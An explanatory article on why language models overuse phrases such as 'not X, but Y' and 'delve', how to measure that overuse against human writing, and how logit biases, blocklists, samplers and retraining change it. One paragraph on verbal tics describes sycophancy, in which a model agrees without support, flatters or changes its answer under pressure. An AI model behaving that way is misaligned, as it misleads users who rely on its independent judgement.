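# Suppressing Words Versus Correcting the Cause of a Language Model's Verbal Habits

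## What a learned verbal habit is and where it can be changed

A large language model is a program that writes text in small steps, each time estimating from the text so far what is likely to come next. In training, such models acquire verbal habits, which are wordings or sentence patterns that they use across many conversations more often than the context calls for. Perhaps the best-known habit is denying one description of a thing and then asserting a grander one. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "We do not sell products. We build experiences." and the pattern's name in classical rhetoric, epanorthosis.

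Plenty of these contrasts are useful. If a user says a faster processor didn't help a slow computer, an answer that rules out the processor and names the disk corrects a belief the user may well hold. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) use a case like this to separate needed contrasts from unneeded ones in Mandarin, where the pattern is *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). They found that five commercial models use it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. They had a Claude model label 307 of those uses in context, with an audit afterwards. Only four were wrong, but 52.8% were correct and unneeded, usually because nobody had suggested X or the text had already dealt with it.

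A developer who wants a model to produce fewer idle contrasts can suppress them or correct their cause. Suppression is quicker. The developer puts the phrase on a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or text patterns that the system is set to prevent or penalise. This lowers the rate of the listed wording without changing what makes the model likely to produce it. Root-cause correction is slower and changes the reward, the training data or the internal representation that produces the habit.

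Suppression works on a finished model, which is a large practical advantage. But Peng and colleagues warn that it removes the good uses along with the bad, and it may only move the habit elsewhere. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied "rather than" in research papers on language processing. They expect that if the phrase alone were suppressed, another form would take over its function. OpenAI seems to be trying a bit of both suppression and correction. Laurentia Romaniuk, an OpenAI product manager for model behaviour, concedes that ChatGPT uses the contrast too often, according to Vesti.bg's *Малката фраза, която издава ИИ и която хората вече копират*, a Bulgarian version of Will Oremus's article for The Atlantic. She adds that the company is working to widen the chatbot's repertoire and that users can try custom instructions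 in the meantime.

### From context to text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it converts each token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. At the last position this leaves one list of numbers, *h*, that encodes what the model has computed about the continuation. In the usual design the model then compares *h* with a stored list *w*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score:

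$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the likeliest tokens. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The bottleneck is": "not" with a logit of 2, "disk" with 1 and "the" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio of two probabilities is then *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so only the gaps between logits matter, and each extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. A sampler draws one token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

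A small change in token probabilities can create a mannerism. Suppose a reply has twenty places where a contrast could begin, each with an independent 1% chance. About 18% of replies will contain at least one contrast. Raising the chance to 5% increases that share to 64%, and requires adding only 1.65 to the logit of the opening token. But no single logit corresponds to the habit, because the token "not", which opens the contrast, also opens many sentences worth keeping.

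A developer can intervene at each step of the calculation. An instruction in the prompt changes the input context. Researchers can alter *h* directly while the model runs. A logit bias adds a fixed number to a chosen token's score before softmax. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sampler that scans the text after each new token. Once a listed phrase is complete, the sampler goes back to where the phrase began and has the model choose again. None of these methods changes the model's weights, which are the stored numbers that determine how context becomes logits. Further training does change them.

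### Where training comes in

Developers set the weights in several stages, and a habit can enter or grow at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. The resulting base model continues text in the style of its sources, including their rhetorical figures.

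In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses written by people or other models. It still trains by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller and more selective body of text. If the examples use a phrase often, the model learns that phrase along with the helpfulness.

Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Developers may train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, or train the language model on them directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes the direct approach, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

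In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be a reward model or a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a math problem is right.

Judgements in the last two stages usually cover the whole response. A rater who prefers an answer for its accuracy does not mark which phrases made it better, so a phrase that merely appears often in good answers can also become more probable. Some raters may like the phrase itself. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that judging responses one at a time also misses the effect of repetition. A sentence that disowns a stronger claim can seem careful in a single answer and become a fault only when the same move recurs throughout a long text, which raters cannot see when they compare two short answers. This is a conjecture, but it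 would explain how readers' own judgements could produce a habit that readers dislike.

### Rate, disposition and cause

Discussions of verbal habits often confuse three things that need different evidence. The rate of a wording is how often it appears in a model's outputs. The disposition is the model's learned tendency to make a certain rhetorical move, whatever words it uses. The training cause is whatever in the data, judgements or rewards gave the model that disposition.

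A developer can make a model use some wordings less often without changing the disposition behind them. In *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, used a set of well-known giveaways such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers, but used corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often. A reader who checked only for the well-known words would conclude that the model had no particular habits. Druck measured only outputs, so we cannot tell from his figures whether OpenAI targeted those words or their use fell for some other reason.

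Nobody can infer a disposition from the count of a single phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues treat "rather than" as one form of a more general move, in which a writer negates or plays down an alternative and affirms the real claim. Other forms include "instead of", "X, not Y" and "not only X but Y". "Rather than" rose from 0.134 occurrences per 1,000 words in research papers from 2019 to 0.993 in papers from 2026, many of which were probably written with a model's help. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 over the same period, so anyone who counted only that phrase would have reported a decline.

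Context matters as much as the choice of words. The preprint that Dolan describes found early signs that models overuse the contrast in some genres and underuse it in others, which a single overall rate would hide. Peng and colleagues come closer to measuring the disposition by asking whether anything in the context made X worth rejecting. They found nothing that did in 24.1% of the models' uses, compared with 12.1% of human uses. The human figure rests on only 33 uses, so the size of the gap is uncertain. This is still the right sort of evidence, because it concerns when the model uses the contrast, which a count alone cannot show.

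Evidence about the training cause is harder to get. Peng and colleagues compared successive training stages in five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In all five, the Mandarin contrast was more frequent after SFT than in the base model, and in the two families with a DPO version, it was more frequent still after DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested one of those two, Tülu 3, by having an 8-billion-parameter version write research papers in English after each stage of its tuning. They found "rather than" rare throughout, and no more frequent at the end than after SFT. The two studies differ in language, construction and task, and the open models mostly use the contrast sparingly in both, so neither result refutes the other. Peng and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. To show that particular data caused the rise, someone would have to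 retrain a model with those data changed and everything else held fixed.

People use "root cause" in two senses. It can mean the mechanism inside the finished model, which is the pattern in *h* and the weights behind it that raise the score of an unnecessary contrast. It can also mean the training process that built this mechanism. A developer who edits the mechanism changes the current model, but the next model may learn the habit again from the same data and judgements. Correcting the data or the reward helps prevent the habit in later models, but doesn't change the existing model until it is trained further.

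There may also be more than one training cause. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are un tic de limbaj ușor de recunoscut*, a Romanian news article, lists several possible causes of the contrast. Books and web pages already contain many examples of it. The AI researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty suggests that human raters may have repeatedly scored answers in this form higher because they seemed better argued. Chatbot-written text can also end up in the training data of later chatbots. These causes could reinforce one another, since pretraining would supply the form, tuning would make it more probable, and the output would become part of the next round of pretraining data. If so, removing one cause would lower the rate but might leave it well above the human level. Other habits have narrower origins. Mentions of goblins, for example, apparently spread from one ChatGPT personality to OpenAI's other models.

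### Loops, tics and flattery

Looping, in which a model writes the same clause over and over within one text, is unrelated to habits in this sense. Paech and colleagues trace research on the problem to Holtzman and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that methods that seek the most probable continuation can produce bland, looping text. A common remedy is to penalize tokens that would repeat what the text already contains. The DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") sampler, for instance, penalizes word-for-word repeats of earlier sequences.

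Paech and colleagues find that DRY reliably prevents loops but cannot identify patterns that emerge across many separate generations. The sampler checks only the current text. If ten thousand people each receive one reply containing one "not X, but Y", no reply repeats the pattern, so the sampler has nothing to penalise. Even a reply with three such contrasts may go unpenalised, because X and Y change each time and only a few common words repeat.

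*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent repair for looping at Xiaomi. The company diagnosed repeated tool calls (requests to outside programs) in its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model and replaced the model behind its service on 25 September 2026. Xiaomi's measure counted identical calls within a single response, so it gave no information about the model's catchphrases before or after the repair.

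Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". To identify one, an observer has to see the expression repeatedly, across comparable contexts or within a long conversation. Frequency alone is not enough, since a technical term may need repeating and reassurance may suit a personal disclosure. Their scheme separates repeated clauses and passages, which it calls "local repetition", from favourite words, stock openings and rhetorical templates such as the formulaic contrast.

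They also separate tics from sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of independent judgement. Its signs are unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and changes of answer under pressure when the user has offered no new evidence. A model can be sycophantic in a single sentence, and one that endlessly repeats its pet phrases can still reject a false claim. The two overlap when the flattery is itself a stock phrase, as when every reply opens by praising the question. A researcher can detect a tic by counting the phrase and checking whether each use had a purpose, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Wu and colleagues point out that a blocklist can alter surface words without changing judgements, so a model that can no longer open with "You're absolutely right" may go on agreeing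 with the same mistake in plainer language.

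## Measuring an overused phrase against human writing

How often a phrase appears in a model's output is evidence of overuse only when compared with how often it appears in human writing of the same genre. A researcher has the model answer a fixed set of prompts, counts the phrase the same way in the answers and in the human text, and divides the model's rate by the human rate. The prompts have to stay fixed because style varies with them. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 models in English and Czech in which the output's grammar varied with the prompt and the language as well as the model.

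In an invented example, a developer suspects that a customer-support chatbot overuses "it's worth noting". She samples 500 replies totaling 100,000 words and finds the phrase 60 times. In 250,000 words that human support staff wrote before the company had a chatbot, she finds it 30 times. The chatbot's rate is 6 per 10,000 words and the human rate is 1.2, so the ratio is 5. Comparing raw counts would give a ratio of only 2, because the human sample is larger.

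Dividing by length matters in real data too. Zamaraeva and colleagues found 0.65 uses of "rather than" per research paper in 2019 and 8.0 in 2026, a twelvefold rise. The papers had also grown 67% longer, so the rise per word was about sevenfold.

Peng and colleagues break a rate per word down into the share of answers that contain the pattern, the number of uses in each of those answers, and the length of the answers. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the Mandarin contrast in 31.6% of its answers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 23.5%, so someone who reads one answer a day would see it more often with Luna. But DeepSeek's rate per 10,000 characters was higher, at 2.97 against 2.54.

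### Finding a model's favourite phrases

The developer in the example already had a phrase in mind. Paech and colleagues start without one. Before their sampler blocks anything, their software has a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts posted on Reddit. It removes very common words such as "the", then counts every remaining word and every sequence of two or three words. For each pattern *p* it computes

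$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where *f* is the pattern's frequency in each body of text. For gemma-3-12b, an open-weight model from Google, the name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513. "Shimmered" reached 2,882 and "stammered" 2,043. The highest ratio they list for a three-word sequence was 1,192, for "heart hammered ribs", which is what remains of a clause like "her heart hammered against her ribs".

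The figures for single words are probably too high, because Paech and colleagues compared a model's stories with general language. They took the human frequencies from wordfreq, a software library that records how common words are. Stories use "stammered" and the names of heroines more often than news reports or encyclopedia entries do. If human fiction used "stammered" 20 times as often as general language does, the model's ratio against human fiction would be about 100. For longer sequences they used a fairer baseline, a mix of fiction from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works. The headline number for sequences, 1,192, is therefore more believable than the one for single words, which is some 70 times larger.

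Very large ratios are also unstable. When a phrase occurs once in the human text, a second occurrence would halve its ratio, and when it never occurs, the ratio is undefined. Paech and colleagues separately list the words and sequences that never occur in their human text, and their settings for a 2,000-item list reserve 480 places for them.

A ratio also doesn't show how often a reader will meet the phrase. A word can be a thousand times more common in a model's writing than in human writing and still appear only once in a hundred stories. The plain count is a better measure of how often readers will see it. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts, an average of more than once per prompt.

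A pattern qualifies only if it appears in answers to at least three prompts, because otherwise one long story could push its hero's name up the list. The 120 most over-represented words and the top 40 sequences of each length then form the model's profile. Paech and colleagues compared the profiles of 67 models. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the word lists, and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7% of the lists of three-word sequences. Apart from these shared patterns, profiles were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a blocklist made for one model may miss much of what another overuses.

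Some entries may have little to do with style. "Containment" and "addendum" were each on about three quarters of the lists. They look like words from mock official reports, a popular form of online fiction. If some prompts invited such reports, people answering them would have used the same words, and comparing the model with a baseline of general language can't show that. Paech and colleagues warn that a profile is specific to its domain, so one drawn from fiction won't describe a model's professional writing.

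### Choosing the human text

The date of the human text can matter as much as its genre. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of real research papers and had them write the rest, so the human and model texts covered the same topics. When the originals were from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals, a ratio of 18. When they were from 2026, the figures were 2.24 and 1.06, a ratio of about 2.

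Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, tested on fewer papers, shows the problem even more clearly. Its rate was about 11 times that of the 2019 originals (0.75 against 0.07) but slightly below that of the 2026 originals (1.03 against 1.11). Many of the 2026 papers were probably written with a model's help, so a comparison with them alone would make Opus seem to write like a person. A baseline therefore has to predate chatbots, even though that means comparing a current model with older prose.

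The mix of genres can also change the result. Peng and colleagues collected 572,412 Chinese characters of human text covering eight kinds of task. They found the contrast only 38 times, all in four of the eight, and compared models with people on those four. The human rate was 0.942 per 10,000 characters in those four tasks and 0.664 across all eight. They found that models use the contrast at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. Dividing by the lower human rate would have raised that to 3.6 to 13.1 times. Their choice was the more cautious one, and it was consistent because the model figures covered the same four tasks.

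The ratios all divide by a count of only 38. If the uses were independent, that count would be compatible with a true average of about 27 to 52. For the model with the lowest ratio, 2.5, this uncertainty alone would give a range of about 1.8 to 3.6. All five models would still be above the human rate, but their exact ratios deserve little weight.

### From phrases to a construction

A researcher can find "heart hammered ribs" by searching for those words, but finding every "not X, but Y" takes a search pattern that matches the words around X and Y, because X and Y vary. Using such patterns, Paech and colleagues found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models' fiction as in human writing.

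Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, measured the construction genre by genre in English. He prompted three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) for short texts in each genre, without mentioning correction or any figure of speech. He cut the model and human texts into windows of a few hundred words and counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". His Epanorthosis Index for a genre *g* is the model's density divided by the human density for that genre:

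$$EI_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

An index of 1 means that the model matches the human rate. Boggia obtained the following results, with densities per 10,000 words:

| Genre | Human text | Human density | Model density | Index | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Wikipedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | Wikinews | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | Research preprints | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
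| Fiction | Arthur Conan Doyle | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | Stack Exchange | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | John Stuart Mill, *On Liberty* | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | Lincoln, Jefferson and others | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The models exceeded the human rate in speeches and fell below it in informal answers. The excess came from the two larger models, Sonnet at 37 and Opus at 46, while Haiku matched the human rate at 15. General wordiness doesn't explain the excess, since in speeches the models used neutral connecting words much less often than the human speakers did.

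If every genre counts equally, the models' density is only about 1.3 times the human one, because the shortfall in some genres offsets the excess in others. To avoid this cancellation, Boggia proposes taking the logarithm of each index, dropping the minus signs and averaging the results. On his figures, the models' density in a typical genre is too high or too low by a factor of nearly two.

The *p* column comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "human" and "model" among the windows 5,000 times and records how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Oratory and informal answers are the only genres at or below the conventional threshold of 0.05. But Boggia ran seven tests, and seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one such result even if the models matched people in every genre. The simplest correction divides the threshold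 by seven, which lowers it to about 0.007. Neither result meets that threshold, and Boggia calls both suggestive.

The human sample is also small. The baseline for argument is one book by John Stuart Mill, so an index of 1.3 means that Claude uses the contrast slightly more than Mill did. The speeches are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If they contain more of the contrast than modern speeches, they raise the human density and make the models' excess look smaller than it is. Boggia therefore seems to have it backwards in suggesting that the denser rhetoric of the period may account for part of the gap in oratory. All three models also come from one developer, so the pattern could be peculiar to Claude.

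### When the detector errs more on one side

Some of the text that a search pattern matches isn't an example of the habit. The share of matches that are genuine is the pattern's precision, which can differ a great deal between human and model text. The errors cancel in the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate only when precision is the same for both.

Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol judge 50 matches of each pattern from each set of papers. Every match of "rather than" was genuine. For "X, not Y", only 38% were genuine in the 2019 papers, against 94% in the 2026 papers, partly because a comma before "not" often doesn't mark a contrast. The raw rate of that pattern rose about fourfold, from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words, but this understates the increase. Multiplying each rate by the share of genuine matches gives a tenfold rise, from 0.019 to 0.189. A human check of 20 matches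 from each set put the genuine shares at 35% and 75%, which would make the rise about ninefold.

Boggia found a wider gap when he tested an Italian version of his detector. He and a second annotator independently marked genuine corrections in 206 windows of about 150 words each and then settled their disagreements. Precision was 0.82 on the model-written windows and 0.17 on the human ones. Models tend to use the frame in its textbook form, while people use the same words mostly for ordinary contrast. The detector also missed about half of the genuine corrections. It did worst on transcribed speech, where Italians mostly correct themselves with words such as *cioè* ("that is") and *diciamo* ("let's say"), which it doesn't look for.

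Boggia did not validate the English detector separately. If it had the same precision as the Italian one, correcting for this would multiply every index in the table by nearly five. The index for oratory would rise from 2.2 to about 11, and the index for informal answers from about 0.16 to 0.76. The overshoot would be far larger, and the undershoot would almost disappear. These figures are only illustrative, because precision may differ in English, the Italian test included only 26 model-written windows, and the calculation ignores missed corrections. But an error in this direction makes people seem to use the figure more than they do, so the undershoot is the more doubtful of Boggia's two findings.

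Better software would not remove the whole difficulty, because people disagree about whether a sentence corrects anything. Boggia's two annotators gave the same label to 66% of the candidates, when chance alone would produce about 48% agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this much disagreement, a ratio can look more precise than it is.

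### The rate to aim for

Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre rather than zero, and he judges his own attempts to reduce the habit, by instruction and by further training, against that rate. By his figures, people use about one such contrast per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles and about 17 in argumentative essays. A blanket ban would make Claude's essays less like human writing, because its current rate of 22 is much closer to 17 than zero is. A uniform cut would have a similar fault, since it would lower the rate even in genres where the model already uses the contrast no more than people do.

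Readers' reactions also support a target above zero. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two members of their team label uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. In the 2019 papers, which reflect the older human rate, one annotator found four of 248 uses annoying and the other found none. In the 2026 papers, they found 75 and 54 of 652 uses annoying.

A model can use contrasts as often as people do and still use more of them where they aren't needed. Peng and colleagues classed a third of the human uses in their sample as correct but unneeded, compared with just over half of the models' uses. If a developer cut a model's rate to the human level but the unneeded share stayed the same, the model's text would still contain about 1.6 times as many unneeded contrasts as human text of the same length.

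## Blocking words while the model generates text

A developer who has settled on a target rate can push a finished model towards it by applying a logit bias at every step. At a temperature of 1, a bias of *b* changes a token's probability from *p* to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

The bias multiplies the token's term in the softmax sum by *e*ᵇ, and the denominator is the new total. Rearranging gives a simpler rule for the odds, which are the probability that the token appears divided by the probability that it doesn't:

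$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So the bias multiplies the token's odds by *e*ᵇ. The terms for all the other tokens stay as they were, and softmax divides them by the same new total, so their odds relative to one another don't change at that step. An invented example, in which the likeliest next word is "delve", gives these probabilities:

| Next token | No bias | Bias of −2 | Full ban |
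|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| "explore" | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| "dig" | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The bias of −2 cuts the odds of "delve" from 1 to about 0.14, and "explore" remains about 1.7 times as likely as "dig" in every column. A full ban sets the logit to minus infinity, though a bias of −100 has the same effect in practice.

The remaining tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, regardless of meaning. If "explore" is another word the model overuses, a full ban on "delve" doubles the probability of "explore". This is the simplest way for substitute wording to appear.

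A given bias cuts an unlikely token's probability by a much larger factor than a near-certain token's. A bias of −2 reduces a probability of 0.01 to 0.0014, a sevenfold cut, but reduces 0.99 only to 0.93. For a one-token word that is never very likely at any single step, the bias needed to match the human rate is therefore about minus the natural logarithm of the overuse ratio. A word that the model uses at five times the human rate would need a bias of −ln 5, or about −1.6. If most of the uses come at points where the word is nearly certain, the same bias will barely lower the rate.

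### Later steps read a different text

The bias is applied after the model has computed *h* and the logits, so it doesn't change that computation. Whatever made "delve" likely is still there and will make it likely again at the next opportunity. But the token that the sampler picks instead becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can affect everything generated afterward.

Reasoning models commonly write *wait*, *hmm* and similar words in their working before they answer, often where they stop to check it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting a single "wait" raised the probability of further ones about a hundredfold. If each use of a word makes later uses more likely, blocking one also prevents some of the later ones.

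A forced choice can also lead the model astray. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tested this with an extreme ban. Whenever the model's likeliest next token would start a new word, they blocked that token and made the model take the runner-up. They measured the size of each push in bits:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{chosen}}}$$

Replacing "delve" with "explore" in the example above would be a push of one bit.

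The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and looked only at problems each model normally solved. Under the ban, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B still solved 90% of them, while that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved only 16%. Llama often repeated a fragment until it reached the length limit, or never reached an answer. It rarely failed because of a single arithmetic slip. Answers under the ban were about 1.4 times as long on average.

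An ordinary blocklist intervenes far less often than this, so the figures are weak evidence of how much harm a ban on "delve" would do. They do suggest that the harm depends on the model, and it also depends on the kind of text. In Python programming tasks, almost nothing survived the ban because keywords such as "return" have no synonyms. A blocklist meant for prose can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it includes "landscape", for example, the model can't name the print setting.

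### Words made of several tokens

The algebra describes one token, but a blocked word usually corresponds to several. A tokenizer typically stores "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and "wait" with a space before it as separate entries, and a ban has to cover them all. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contained one of their listed words, then removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". Their list also included "any" and "now", which occur inside "many" and "know", so the search results need careful checking.

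Longer words are harder to ban because the tokenizer splits them. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which is split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" prevents "catatonic", but also every other word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself. Banning phrases this way does more damage, since a ban on the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" removes the word "voice" from everything the model writes.

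A system can instead wait until the listed item is almost complete and block only its last token. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used this design. If a listed sequence consists of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₗ, the rule for the logit of its last token is

$$\tilde z_{s_L} = -\infty \quad \text{if the text so far ends in } s_1, \ldots, s_{L-1}$$

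and otherwise the logit keeps its normal value. The model can now write about cats. In a sentence that called for "catatonic", however, it has already written "cat" when the ban takes effect, and it has to continue from there.

Kamijo and colleagues found that blocking tokens in the middle of words severely damages performance. When they left word beginnings alone and blocked the two most likely tokens at each later step within a word, accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 1%, compared with 81% when they blocked tokens only at word beginnings. This test again used constant blocking, whereas a last-token ban would act only on listed words. A last-token ban also suits phrases better than single words. After "voice barely above a", the model can write "murmur" instead of "whisper", although it has already written most of the cliché.

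### Penalties without a blocklist

Some samplers discourage repetition without any list of words. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount *a* from a token's logit for each of the *c* times it has already appeared in the text:

$$z_i' = z_i - a\,c_i$$

A frequency penalty doesn't affect the first use of a word, but it grows large for words such as "the", which every text needs to repeat. The count also restarts with each conversation, so a frequency penalty, like the DRY sampler, doesn't reduce a phrase that appears once in each of many conversations.

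XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", removes the highest-probability tokens above a threshold, regardless of what the text already contains. This pushes the model towards less usual continuations. Paech and colleagues object that the most probable tokens are not necessarily the ones a model overuses. A contrast can appear in most replies without ever being the top choice, in which case XTC would not remove it.

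### The Antislop sampler

The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues avoids the problem of shared first tokens by letting the model finish the listed phrase before it acts. It works as follows:

1. As the model writes, the sampler scans the text for listed words, phrases and patterns.
2. When it finds a complete match, it discards everything back to the match's first token.
3. It lowers the probability of that token at that position, by a factor that depends on a setting called the ban strength, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1:

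$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

4. It discards weak candidates and draws a token again. If the same token comes up, it lets the phrase stand at that position, because otherwise it could loop forever.

Step 3 amounts to a logit bias of about −23*s* at a single position, where *s* is the strength. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100, and a strength of 1 divides it by ten billion, which is effectively a full ban. The sampler acts on "cat" only when "atonic" follows, so it leaves "cat" alone in a sentence about pets.

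A ban strength below 1 gives what Paech and colleagues call a soft ban, which lets a listed word through when the model has no good alternative. In their example, "tapestry" is on the blocklist, the ban strength is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", so the sampler goes back to the position where "Tapestry" appeared. The word had a probability of 0.99 there, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. The sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural".

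In step 4, the sampler applies a filter called min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, here 0.1. "Mural" has only about 0.05 times the reduced probability of "Tapestry", so the filter removes it and leaves "Tapestry", the essay's proper subject, as the only candidate. In a story where "tapestry" was one of several plausible words, the same hundredfold cut would nearly always have led to a different word.

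The protection depends on the strength setting. At 0.3, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.00099, and "Mural", at about half that value, would pass the filter. The user might then receive an essay on the art of murals. A developer has to choose a strength that removes habitual uses of a word but keeps requested ones, and has to test both.

The sampler can also block a construction such as "not X, but Y", which no list of tokens can do. Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns for this construction that allow up to about a hundred characters between the negation and the correction. When a match covers two sentences, the sampler goes back to the negation and has the model write both again. With these patterns, its rate in the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell to zero. Forms of the contrast that the patterns don't cover could have escaped both the ban and the count. The sampler removes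 useful contrasts along with unnecessary ones.

### How the sampler compares with token bans

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token bans on gemma-3-12b, using blocklists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The token bans applied a logit bias of −100 to the first token of each pattern. In each condition, the model wrote 1,000 pieces of fiction, which GPT-5 graded on spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality.

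Without any blocking, the model's writing scored 67.8 out of 100. The sampler suppressed every listed pattern and raised the score slightly. Token bans on 8,000 patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the output repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider token bans unusable from 2,000 patterns on, because banning the first tokens of thousands of phrases also bans much of the ordinary vocabulary.

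A quirk of the grader is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 40 points. But Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with the crudest kind of token ban. They did not test blocking only the last token of each phrase, which would have left far more of the vocabulary available. The small rise in the sampler's own score is weaker evidence, because the grading emphasised obvious defects and was done entirely by a language model.

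The sampler slows generation because the model has to rewrite everything the sampler discards. Throughput, the amount of text a server produces in a given time, fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues reasonably call these worst-case figures, since few developers need even 1,000 patterns and a shorter list would trigger fewer returns. Their server version also wasted work by generating text in chunks and checking each chunk only when it was complete. Still, the sampler added enough extra work that they developed FTPO, which trains the model to avoid the listed phrases without the sampler.

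The sampler also requires more access to the model than a fixed logit bias, which many commercial model services offer as an ordinary setting. The sampler needs the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position and the ability to restart the model from an earlier point, so a customer whose service returns only finished text can't use it.

### When blocking words changes the answer

Banning words can change how much a reasoning model writes as well as which words it uses. Wang and colleagues banned "wait", "but", "however", "check" and about a dozen similar words. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the average working of the model QwQ-32B shrank from 15,240 tokens to 10,548. Its accuracy over five runs went from 66.7% to 68.0%, which is two more correct answers in 150 and could easily be chance.

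Banning words to save tokens can also lower accuracy. With the same ban, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a smaller model that reasons about images, used 60% fewer tokens on one benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5%.

A more selective ban may reduce that risk. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that "wait" tends to have a lower probability when the model then only confirms what it already has. The method blocks "wait" only when the word's probability is below a threshold. This shortened outputs without reducing accuracy, and the model could still use other words to begin a check when necessary.

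Yu and colleagues banned a longer list of words associated with reflection, including "hmm", "maybe", "I" and "we", in two small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The models stopped using these words but still did much of their checking. Accuracy on the first attempt rose in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and fell in three. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on a broad set of academic questions but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. Each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is tight for hard problems, so some of the gains may have come from shorter reasoning that reached an answer before the limit.

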